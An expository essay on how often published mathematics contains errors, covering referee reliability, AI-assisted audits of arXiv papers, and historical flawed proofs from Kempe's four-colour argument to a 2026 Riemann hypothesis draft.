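Some of the referees whose reports Greiffenhagen collected certified that everything was correct. Others said only that they had found no mistakes, or that they felt comfortable with the overall structure but had not checked every detail. An editor who receives a thin report can ask for another, but may already have kept the author waiting for months. Some editors admitted that in this situation they reluctantly publish the paper.

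Sometimes nobody can tell whether a proof is correct. One interviewee and a colleague had spent several weeks on a paper they did not believe, but had not found a mistake. An editor asked several people for quick opinions on another paper and got no replies. Someone at a party later told the editor that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error.

Geist and colleagues tried to measure how well referees agree at mathematics conferences, because mathematics journals seldom use more than one referee. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two referees agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for one mathematics conference, while it averaged 0.13 for journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. This seems to suggest that mathematicians judge papers much more objectively than researchers in those fields.

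But Löwe (2022), in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*, argues that kappa can't show this, because a referee's recommendation mixes correctness with taste. In his model, referees reject a paper if they find a fatal flaw and otherwise accept it with some fixed probability. Suppose that 20% of papers have a fatal flaw, that referees always find it, and that each referee independently likes half of the remaining papers. Two referees then agree 60% of the time. Each rejects 60% of papers overall, so chance alone would give 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% agreement, and

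kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17.

These referees never miss a fatal flaw, yet their kappa is about as low as the neuroscientists'. If referees instead miss the flaw in a fifth of the flawed papers but accept every sound one, kappa is about 0.76. So we can't tell from kappa alone how many errors referees miss.

Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees valued refereeing anyway. One said that it "adds a bit of certainty", and some editors refuse to publish a paper that relies on a result no journal has accepted. Many readers trust a published proof more than that. Frans and Kosolosky quote a professor, interviewed by Weber, who assumes that a proof in a journal is correct and does not try to check it, though others Weber interviewed do. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) reports that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a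 proof before they rely on it without checking it themselves. Experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, and a single referee cannot provide that variety.

### Should journals state their standards?

Readers of a journal usually can't tell how carefully anyone checked a particular paper. Frans and Kosolosky want referees to say publicly which parts they checked and which they could not. In *On different reliability standards in current mathematical research*, Skopenkov (2021) wants journals and mathematicians to state their reliability standards. He compares a proof to a medicine, whose users need to know whether it passed its tests and how good the tests were. General promises of rigour are easy to make, so he asks journals to publish their opinions on specific examples.

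His own standard is that a paper should be a "reliable reference", meaning others can use its results without repeating the author's checks. He advises authors to consult specialists before posting a preprint, and to say in its first lines whether it is finished or preliminary. Like Jaffe and Quinn, he worries that a claim without a full proof discourages others from writing one.

One of Skopenkov's examples is a dispute of his own. In January 2019 he told Karim Adiprasito that he could not find where Adiprasito's preprint derived the Grünbaum–Kalai–Sarkaria conjecture, a problem in combinatorics and topology, from its main theorem. Adiprasito replied that the conjecture followed from the theorem and a corollary in the paper. Skopenkov objected that the corollary relied on a property that the opening sections neither defined nor gave a reference for. At first he thought the gap was very minor,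 and he does not claim that it is impossible to fill. But he measures a gap partly by how long the author takes to publish the details after a reviewer asks for them, and by March 2022 he was calling this one a three-year gap. A journal could reasonably side with either of them, but if it said which, readers would know whether it expects authors to write out such steps.

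## How often is published mathematics wrong?

Referees often skip steps that look plausible, so some errors must get published. Judging by the available counts, about a third of papers contain a non-trivial error. Far fewer have a seriously wrong result, and estimates range from about 2% to 13%. The counts differ partly because they measure different things, and none comes from experts checking every proof in a random sample of published papers.

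### Lists and reviews

In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. The list shows that good mathematicians make mistakes, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out sound papers and any errors Lecat missed. Counting journal corrections doesn't help much either, since authors report few of their errors that way.

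Estimating how often papers contain errors requires reading a known set of them carefully. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which assesses papers after they appear, and was one of its few reviewers who read the papers closely. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) used these reviews to estimate the error rate in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*. He counted incorrect statements that the author had believed, whether in a proof or in a result, and left out typos and mistakes that were easy to correct. Such errors were reported in 17 of the first 51 reviews and 28 of all 84, a third in both cases.

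For about ten years, Lamport said in talks that there was evidence that a third of published, refereed papers contained incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised and wrote that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. Only 11 of the 84 reviews (13%) reported a false result. In the other 17 papers with errors, Bergman found an error in a proof but did not report that the result was false.

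With only 84 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%, even if they were a random selection from the literature. But they all came from Bergman's own field, ring theory, and Lamport extends the figure to other fields only because he knows of no reason why they should differ much. Lamport also had to judge what each author had believed. He took some comfort from getting the same count for the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart, but he admits that he classed one borderline review as error-free so that the total would match. Bergman may also have missed errors, in which case a third is too low.

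### Rivin's audit

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman could. Most of the AI audits use arXiv, the preprint server where mathematicians usually post their work. Only some of these papers later pass peer review, so the audits cover a mixture of published and unpublished mathematics.

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an AI system over tens of thousands of arXiv papers. The system tried to prove each paper's theorems independently, compared its proofs with the author's, and gave a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". It reported errors in about one paper in ten overall, with rates of 11.4% in dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 6.1% in category theory and 3.6% in geometric topology.

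Rivin's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives a total of more than 37,000 papers, the conclusion gives more than 65,000, and the table of results adds up to about 49,000. The error rate given for category theory is 6.1% in some passages and 0% in others.

A bigger problem is that Rivin does not report how many of the findings a person checked, or how many of the checked findings were right. He writes that he began with mathematics because, as a mathematician, he could better validate the system's output. He also says the system found errors in his own papers, but doesn't describe them.

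The most detailed evidence concerns seven papers by Leonhard Euler. In four of them, Euler and the system were both judged to be wrong. In one of these four, the system tried to refute Euler with the series 1 + x + x³ + x⁴ + x⁶ + x⁷ + … and described the gaps between the exponents as unbounded, although every gap is either 1 or 2.

We can't turn the share of papers the system flagged into an error rate without knowing how often it was right. Suppose that 4% of papers contain errors, and that a system catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 7% of sound papers. It will flag 3.2% + 6.7% ≈ 10% of all papers, and about two thirds of its flags will be false. If instead 20% of papers contain errors, a system that catches half of them and raises no false alarms will also flag 10% of all papers.

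### How quickly AI got better at finding errors

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (May 2025) tested whether AI models could find known errors in scientific papers. Their benchmark, SPOT, contained 83 papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged by correcting or retracting the work. The researchers gave each model a full paper and asked it to list the errors and where they were.

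The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average, and only 6.1% of its reports (roughly 19 of about 315) matched a known error. After examining examples with experts, Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the other reports included genuine errors that nobody had noticed.

o3 did better on errors in equations and proofs, which made up 37 of the 91. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of these at least once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%, and the other models in that comparison found less than 5%. However, the models rarely found the same errors again when Son and colleagues repeated the test, so a single run that found nothing was weak evidence that a paper was sound.

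AI checking soon moved from benchmarks to new research. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, December 2025) described a Google tool that helped authors check their papers before submitting them to STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* that Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia caught an error that cryptography experts had missed. By October 2026, researchers were using AI to search hundreds of mathematics papers for false theorems.

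### Searching for counterexamples

That October study came from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, one of the study's authors, summarised it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, pick out each arXiv paper's main theorems and look for counterexamples, specific cases in which the theorems fail. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity, though Gehrunger does not say whether people or software did this.

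| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, but the author's intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

A "literal gap" here means a flaw in the wording of a theorem. For example, a theorem stated for every whole number n might fail only at n = 0, when the author obviously meant positive numbers.

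Counterexamples are good evidence because other people can check them without trusting whoever found them. But a search for counterexamples can find only false statements, not true theorems with faulty proofs, which were more common in Bergman's reviews. In the earlier period, 36% of the papers had a minor or major error. This is close to Lamport's figure of a third, but the two measure different things because Lamport left out mistakes that were easy to correct and included faulty proofs of true theorems.

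The major error rate of 1.46% comes from two papers out of 137. At the earlier rate, about eight would have had major errors, and chance would produce two or fewer only about once in a hundred such samples. The rate therefore probably fell, but the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5%. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% (234 of 656) to 61% (83 of 137), which is stronger evidence that something changed.

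Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they now do this. But he adds that recent papers are also partly AI-generated, and that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument an AI wrote.

Recent papers are more reliable if authors are fixing their errors, but they may be no better than older ones if AI-written errors are harder for AI to find. In that case, the checker may miss the same errors the AI writer missed. Both explanations could be true, and these figures can't show how much each contributes. One way to find out would be to plant known errors in papers written with and without AI and compare how many the model catches.

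### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released a much larger collection. Its AI model Gemini 4 had translated papers in mathematics and computer science into Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the computer-checked proofs of 2025 and 2026. *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (Radar Digital, 2026) quotes a count of 27,939 papers, mostly from arXiv. *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* (Noles, 2026) reports that 1,109 of them, or 4.0%, come with a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% for mathematics papers and 5.9% for computer science papers.

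When the AI could not prove its translation of a theorem, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and used Lean to check it. This can show that the translation is false, but the paper may have made a different claim. Suppose a paper defines "number" to mean a whole number above 1, and later states that every number has a prime factor. If the AI translates this as a claim about all positive whole numbers, it can refute its translation with the number 1, even though the paper is correct.

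Google DeepMind calls the collection experimental on the project's page, *Formal Papers*. It says that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers and whether the AI's remarks about the papers are right. Radar Digital reports that the company also warns against treating every discrepancy as an error in the paper, because the cause may be an unstated assumption, a convention or the AI's own mistranslation. The project's records mark the papers as reviewed by an AI agent and their authors as not yet contacted, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). The 4% is therefore the share of papers that need checking, and the share with false results could be quite different.

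Some of the reported flaws are easy to repair. 新智元 describes a paper on Bayesian learning, a statistical method, that assumed a certain function always reaches a lowest value. Not every function does. For example, e⁻ˣ approaches 0 as x grows but never reaches it. Several of the paper's theorems depended on this assumption. The AI stated the assumption as an explicit condition and proved corrected versions of the theorems.

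Other reports are more serious. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, an article by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, describes one about a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*. The paper claims that certain averages approach 1, but in the AI's counterexample their real part stays at one half. The AI proposed a repair for this but also reported several other problems that it could not fix. If the authors confirm these findings, a refereed journal will have published a false theorem.

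### Errors that leave the theorem standing

Most of the errors in these counts seem to leave the theorem true, or true after a slight change. Bergman found errors in 28 papers, and in 17 of them he reported no false result. In MathArena's earlier period, 239 papers had a minor or major error, and 200 of these (84%) needed only a simple repair. For Google DeepMind's collection, miho reports differences in wording and other lesser objections in about 75% of papers, and refuted main results in about 4%.

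At least one author has confirmed a finding from that collection. The AI found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in a refereed paper by the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger. Zeilberger (2026) agreed that the step was wrong, but the lemma was true and the proof was easy to fix. He did not blame the referees, who had probably read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma.

A theorem can still hold when a lemma in the same paper is false. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a correct counterexample to a lemma in one of their papers, from someone they suspected of using AI. The main theorem of that section didn't need the lemma. But the critic had missed a more basic mistake earlier in the paper, an incorrect description of a definition that all the later results use. The author believes that this can be fixed too.

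Errors like these can still do harm, even if the main theorem is safe to cite, because someone may use the false lemma in another proof.

Mathematicians have good reason to trust heavily used results more than results that nobody uses. As Granville observed, mistakes often come out when somebody applies a theorem and derives something false. Suppose that 10% of new results are false, and that each serious use of a false result has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. After two uses without trouble, the chance that a result is false is still about 9%. After 50 uses, the chance that a false result has escaped exposure is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%, so the chance that a surviving result is false is

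(0.10 × 0.08) / (0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90) ≈ 0.9%.

A result that nobody uses stays as doubtful as it was on the day it appeared.

Neither Lamport nor Rivin compared error rates for heavily cited and rarely cited papers, so their counts can't show how large this effect is. Google DeepMind's project can't fully test it either. As Radar Digital explains, the project added well-known theorems as extra axioms where no formal proof was available. If one of these theorems were false, the proofs that depend on it could still pass Lean's check.

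The calculation also assumes that each use of a result tests whether it is correct, but many users cite a result without checking it. Two of the eight false results in Bergman's first 51 reviews were false because they relied on other papers in which he had also found errors. A list of faulty proofs compiled by the cryptographer Bernstein includes a more serious case. In 2022 Mario Berta and colleagues pointed out an error in a proof that Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio had published in 2010. Other researchers had built on the theorem for years, and Berta and colleagues wrote that the error called into question "a number of established results in the literature". The theorem could still have been true, but nobody had a proof of it at that point.

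## How have serious mistakes been caught, admitted and repaired?

The error that Berta and colleagues reported had gone unnoticed for 12 years, even though other researchers were using the theorem. Famous claims tend to attract closer reading, but readers do not always find the errors quickly. The six claims below all failed as first written. Three of the authors repaired their proofs, and one of those repairs led to a new field of mathematics.

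### Kempe's colour swaps

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published his proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. He wanted to show that if four colours are enough for every map with up to a given number of regions, they are also enough for every map with one more. He took a map, left out one region X, coloured the rest with four colours, and tried to put X back.

This is easiest when X has few neighbours. Euler's formula implies that in a map with V regions, at most 3V − 6 pairs of regions share a border. Each pair adds one neighbour to each of its two regions, so the regions' neighbour counts add up to at most 6V − 12. The average is therefore below six, so some region has at most five neighbours.

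If X's neighbours use only three colours, X can have the fourth. Suppose instead that X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbour and collect every region that can be reached by passing only through red and green regions. Such a collection is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because every region bordering the chain is blue or yellow.

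If the chain does not contain the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green, so X can be red. If the chain does contain the green neighbour, the chain and X form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A blue–yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in that chain frees blue for X. This part of the proof is correct.

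When X had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. For example, neighbours 1 to 5, in order around X, might be blue, red, green, yellow and red. If no blue–green chain joins 1 to 3, or no blue–yellow chain joins 1 to 4, a single swap frees blue for X. If both chains exist, the blue–green chain separates 2 from 4, so Kempe could swap red and yellow starting from 2, turning 2 yellow without changing 4. The blue–yellow chain separates 5 from 3, so he could swap red and green starting from 5, turning 5 green without changing 3. That would leave red free for X.

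Either swap works alone, but the first can break the barrier that the second relies on. This happens in a map with just three more regions, P, Q and S:

| Region | Borders, apart from X | At the start | After the swap from 2 | After the swap from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, P, Q | blue | blue | blue |
| 2 | 1, 3, P | red | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | 2, 4, P, S | green | green | red |
| 4 | 3, 5, Q, S | yellow | yellow | yellow |
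| 5 | 1, 4, Q | red | red | green |
| P | 1, 2, 3, Q, S | yellow | red | green |
| Q | 1, 4, 5, P, S | green | green | red |
| S | 3, 4, P, Q | blue | blue | blue |

Initially, the blue–yellow chain 1–P–S–4 separates 5 from 3. The first swap turns P red and breaks this chain, so a red–green chain now runs from 5 through Q and P to 3. The second swap therefore turns 5 green and 3 red, and X's neighbours still use all four colours. Making the swaps in the other order fails in the same way. Making both at once would turn P and Q red, although they share a border.

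A different colouring of this map works with four colours, and Kempe could have avoided the problem by leaving out region 2, which has only four neighbours. But some maps have no region with fewer than five neighbours, so his proof needed the two swaps to work every time.

In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map of 25 regions in which the colour swaps in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem interfere with each other. The next year Kempe told the London Mathematical Society that Heawood was right and that he had not been able to repair the proof. He added that Heawood's map could be coloured with four colours, so it exposed a flaw in his proof but was not a counterexample to the theorem.

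Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof in 1880, and according to Brent it also stood for 11 years before anyone noticed an error. For a decade, this theorem had two published proofs that were both wrong, even though a second proof normally gives more reason to trust a theorem.

Heawood saved part of Kempe's argument by allowing a fifth colour. The only difficult case is then a region whose five neighbours have five different colours, say red, blue, green, yellow and purple in order around it. If no red–green chain joins the red and green neighbours, one can swap red and green in the chain containing the red neighbour, which frees red for the region. If such a chain does join them, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so one can swap blue and yellow in the same way. One swap is always enough, so two swaps cannot interfere with each other. This proves that five colours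 are enough for every map. Kempe's chains also became part of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976.

Heawood made a mistake in the same paper. He gave a formula for how many colours are enough for any map on a surface with holes, such as seven for a ring-shaped surface. He also believed that each surface has a map that needs that many colours, but he had shown this only for the ring. Lothar Heffter pointed out the gap in 1891, and Gerhard Ringel and Ted Youngs completed the proof in 1968.

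### Poincaré's prize memoir

In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered a competition sponsored by King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway. His memoir was about the three-body problem, which is to work out how three masses move under one another's gravity. The judges were Charles Hermite, Karl Weierstrass and Gösta Mittag-Leffler, the editor of the journal *Acta Mathematica*. They gave Poincaré the prize without noticing that one of his main results was false.

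Edvard Phragmén, a young sub-editor at the journal, was preparing the memoir for printing and asked Poincaré about passages he found hard to understand. Brent quotes him as writing that he would not hesitate to call one passage a great mistake if the author "were not what he is". His questions led Poincaré to recheck the argument, and in December 1889 Poincaré admitted an error that invalidated his claim of stability.

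The error concerned a simplified problem in which the third body is too light to affect the other two. Poincaré recorded the state of the system each time it passed through a chosen surface, which turned a continuous motion into a sequence of points. Near an unstable repeating orbit, the points that move towards the orbit as time runs forwards lie on one curve, and those that move towards it as time runs backwards lie on another. Poincaré had argued that the two curves join to form a closed barrier that no trajectory could cross, so a motion that began inside would stay inside for ever.

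In general the curves cross instead of joining up like this. A point where they cross lies on both curves, and so does every later point in its sequence. A single crossing therefore produces infinitely many, which crowd together near the repeating orbit, and the curves have to fold back and forth to meet at all of them. Two motions that start almost identically among these folds can soon become very different. This was the first description of what mathematicians now call chaos.

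The journal had already printed the memoir, and Mittag-Leffler had started to send out copies. He recalled almost all of them and kept the reason quiet. Poincaré wrote a corrected version about twice as long and paid for the extra printing, which cost more than the prize was worth, according to Brent. In the published version he thanked Phragmén for leading him to discover an important error. Readers learned that an earlier version had been wrong but could not compare the two.

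### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles approached Fermat's Last Theorem through elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ − x. Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet had shown that a solution of Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that could not be "modular", meaning that it could not correspond to one of the highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Wiles set out to prove that every elliptic curve in a large class, including any that came from such a solution, is modular. This would mean that no such curve exists, and therefore that Fermat's equation has no solution.

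Wiles reduced this to a kind of counting problem. Modular forms account for some of the algebraic structures that could come from elliptic curves, and he had to show that there were no others. This required a precise upper bound on the size of an object called a Selmer group. He thought he had obtained it by extending a method developed by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach.

Nick Katz heard much of this argument before anyone else. Early in 1993 Wiles presented it to him in a graduate course at Princeton, and Katz did not notice the gap. That summer, as one of the referees, Katz went through his part of the manuscript line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered nearly all his questions quickly. But in late August, about two months after the announcement in Cambridge, one answer did not satisfy Katz. The extended method did not give the bound that Wiles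 needed.

The same expert missed the gap when he heard the argument but found it when he had to check the text, which supports Jaffe and Quinn's view that the written details matter.

Wiles first tried to repair the proof in private. In December 1993, after rumours had spread, he posted a public message saying that the reduction to the Selmer group was correct but that his calculation of the bound was incomplete. Other mathematicians then knew fairly exactly what they could still rely on. He then began working with Richard Taylor, a former student.

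By September 1994 Wiles and Taylor were almost ready to give up. Wiles was trying to understand why the Kolyvagin–Flach method failed when he saw how to return to the approach based on Iwasawa theory that he had abandoned three years earlier. In an interview that Brent quotes, he said the failed method "was all I needed to make my original Iwasawa theory work". The corrected proof appeared in 1995 in two papers, one by Wiles and one by Taylor and Wiles. In 2001 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor extended the result to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers.

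### Babai's running time

A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of the first can give the second. In November 2015 László Babai of the University of Chicago announced a much faster way to test whether two graphs are isomorphic. For graphs with n points, the best proven method took a number of steps that grew roughly like 2 to the power √n. Babai claimed "quasipolynomial" time, in which the exponent grows only like a fixed power of log n.

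His algorithm breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, so its speed depends on how many it creates and how quickly they shrink. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage replaces a problem by q smaller ones, each at most nine tenths of the size. With logarithms to base 2, it takes about 6.6 × log n stages to get from n down to 1. If q is at most 2 to the power (log n)², the total number of problems is at most about

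2^(6.6 × (log n)³).

This is still quasipolynomial. But if the problems shrink more slowly, there are more stages, and the number of problems can become far larger.

Harald Helfgott found a mistake in this part of the analysis while preparing to lecture on the algorithm at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris. One of the steps in which the algorithm called itself could take longer than Babai had calculated. The algorithm still gave correct answers, but Babai no longer had a proof that it was as fast as he had said.

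On 4 January 2017, Babai announced the error on his website, credited Helfgott and withdrew the claim of quasipolynomial time. He also stated a weaker result that he could still prove, which was much better than the old record. Five days later he announced that he had replaced the faulty step and restored the original claim. Helfgott checked the repair and presented the corrected result in his lecture on 14 January.

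Locating an error precisely helps mathematicians repair it, but they can't tell from that alone how hard the repair will be. Babai could work so quickly because the error affected one routine and he knew what a replacement had to do. Wiles also knew which bound was missing, yet he needed about a year to find another way to get it.

### Two claims that readers checked in public

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed several experts a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P does not equal NP. This would mean that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. The manuscript spread online, and within days mathematicians and computer scientists were examining it on blogs and a shared wiki. Much of the discussion took place on the blog of Richard Lipton, who had argued in 1979, with De Millo and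 Perlis, that proof depends on a social process.

Deolalikar's argument concerned k-SAT, the problem of making variables true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. In some random versions of the problem, the solutions fall into many clusters that are far apart. He argued that no fast algorithm could produce solutions with such a complicated structure.

Readers tested Deolalikar's argument on a related problem, k-XORSAT, in which each condition fixes whether the sum of certain variables is odd or even. Its solutions can form the same kind of clusters, but a computer can solve it quickly by adding conditions together to eliminate variables. For example, if x + y is odd and y + z is odd, then x + z must be even. Since Deolalikar's reasoning seemed to apply to this problem too, it would have ruled out this well-known method from linear algebra.

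Neil Immerman found a different flaw. Deolalikar relied on a theorem, which Immerman helped discover, that describes all fast computations in a logical language. The theorem holds only if the language can refer to the order of the data. Immerman explained that the manuscript had in effect dropped this order, so its argument covered only some of the fast computations. Deolalikar posted revised drafts and said he would send an improved version to a journal, but no accepted proof followed.

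Readers using AI models took part in the second public check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced his AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A few hours later Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted on his blog a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Maria Masullo aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The generalized version says the same about a large family of related functions.

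Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that Masullo had used no AI. He also wrote that Brian Conrad, one of the mathematicians who extended Wiles's theorem, had been studying the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to show it to enough people before announcing it. Vakil now asked readers to check it quickly and fill any small gaps.

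About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found "with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). He thanked them and said that all doubts must be resolved to the community's satisfaction before anyone could accept the proof, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026).

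Masullo's plan started from a formula by André Weil that equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes derived a related formula that works for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo wanted to extend it to all primes by showing that all but finitely many contribute nothing. He would then measure functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line of real part 1/2 could appear in the formula. By shrinking the strip, he hoped to show that no zeros lie off the line.

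Important parts of this plan were missing from the draft. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) describes a section meant to combine the separate pieces, which contained only a heading and a footnote reading "Include section". The chapter meant to derive the final result was two pages long and did not state its main theorems, though the next chapter cited one of them. A LessWrong user who went through the draft with AI tools judged that the missing extension to all primes was by itself almost equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

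Readers also reported mistakes in the parts Masullo had written. According to 凤凰网's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), the mathematician John Baez collected reports that an important calculation might be wrong and that another conclusion did not follow. The article adds that Masullo had said the mathematics was finished and only the writing remained. After the draft came out, he said that it was not fit to submit or circulate, that he had known of many errors in it, and that he had meant to spend about a year revising it. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

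Masullo's draft therefore did not prove the hypothesis, but he has not withdrawn the draft and may still complete it. More than 300 pages near the beginning are largely written out, and the formula they develop for individual primes may be a real contribution. Deolalikar's proof was harder to repair, because k-XORSAT cast doubt on his whole strategy. He would have had to find a difference between the two problems that his argument could use.

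The eight hours are only weak evidence of how fast AI can check a finished proof of that length, because people can notice an empty section without AI and the author already knew that there were errors. Still, a reader in 2010 would have struggled to get through 940 pages of specialised number theory in a day, and the AI-assisted readers reported errors in the written parts as well as empty sections. Someone then has to check the reports, since a model can also report errors that aren't there.

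### Patterns in the six cases

| Claim | Time until someone found a serious problem | Who found it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four-colour theorem | 11 years | Heawood | Proof failed; its method proved the five-colour theorem |
| Poincaré, three-body problem | More than a year after he submitted it | Poincaré, after Phragmén's questions | Corrected version described chaotic motion |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | About two months | Katz, as a referee | Repaired with Taylor about a year later |
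| Babai, graph isomorphism | About 14 months | Helfgott, preparing a lecture | Repaired within days |
| Deolalikar, P versus NP | Days | Experts writing on blogs | No accepted proof |
| Masullo, generalized Riemann hypothesis | About eight hours | Readers using AI models | Under major revision |

Phragmén, Katz and Helfgott each had a task that made it difficult to skip a step they did not understand. Phragmén was editing Poincaré's memoir, Katz had to report on a proof, and Helfgott had to explain one to an audience of mathematicians. The prize judges had also read Poincaré's memoir, but they mainly had to decide whether it was the best entry. An editor who wants a proof checked thoroughly might therefore do better to ask a reader to lecture on it than to ask whether it looks right.

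Several of the errors appeared where an author combined parts that worked separately. Each of Kempe's swaps is valid alone, but together they can fail. Poincaré's two curves exist, but they do not join as he thought. Babai's algorithm gave correct answers at every stage, but the stages together could take too long. A referee who checks each lemma and then skims the paragraph that combines them could miss all three errors.

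When Kempe, Wiles and Babai admitted their errors, they also said what the errors did not affect, which is more useful than a bare withdrawal. Kempe said that Heawood had refuted his proof but not the theorem. Mathematicians could keep using Wiles's reduction while he looked for the missing bound. If Babai had simply withdrawn his paper, readers might have thought that the old speed record still stood.

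How long an error lasted probably depended on how much attention the proof received, rather than on its length. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem is short enough to teach in an hour, yet its error survived for 11 years. Few people had reason to test it once a respected journal had published it. Experts doubted Deolalikar's claimed proof, which ran to 100 pages, from the start and looked for the place where it failed, and readers found problems within days.

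### Why famous cases mislead

These cases don't show how often mathematicians find errors, because they include only errors that were found. Suppose that 1,000 papers each contain a serious error and that ten of them are famous. If readers find 90% of the errors in the famous papers and 10% of those in the rest, they find 9 + 99 = 108 in total, or about one in nine. Someone who knows only the famous papers will think that readers find nine in ten.

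Successful repairs are also more likely to be remembered. Brent chose his examples partly to show that even the best mathematicians make mistakes, and partly because correcting a mistake can lead to interesting mathematics. He points out that the stories of Poincaré and Wiles are very similar. In both, a careful reader found an error that invalidated the main result, the author repaired it with difficulty, and the corrected work led to important discoveries. But Poincaré and Wiles are two of the greatest mathematicians of their times, and their problems justified years of effort. A less determined author with a less important theorem might have given up.

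Failed proofs that nobody repairs often leave little record. Hans Rademacher's withdrawn proof of the Riemann hypothesis was famous enough for Time to cover it in *science as you were*, which described the "electrifying news" reaching the journal's editor. But his manuscript is not available, so nobody can say for certain which step failed. Some people have suggested that he assumed the hypothesis was false and derived a contradiction. Brent warns that this method needs special care, because an error anywhere in the argument can also produce a contradiction, which the author may mistake for the one that completes the proof.

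The delays in the table are probably also shorter than is typical, because an error that takes a century to find can't appear in a list made after ten years. A list of the known errors in recent proofs, made at the end of 1889, would have included Poincaré's error, which he had just admitted, but not the errors in Kempe's and Tait's proofs of the four-colour theorem.

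## Why do some errors and disputes last for years?

Kempe conceded the year after Heawood published his map, and most arguments about a proof end that quickly. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, explain this with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's idea of convertibility. Someone with a counterexample to a theorem should be able to follow it through the proof until a step fails. Once both sides are looking at the same faulty step, they rarely disagree for long.

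Cook writes in *Proofs of false statements* that he thinks mathematicians in mainstream areas usually find blunders very quickly. He finds it hard to name false theorems that people believed for a long time, though he mentions a statement by Kurt Gödel that stood for over 30 years. The errors and disputes below also lasted for years. In some cases experts had reasons not to look closely, and in others somebody objected but the objection didn't settle the matter.

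### Severi and the Italian geometers

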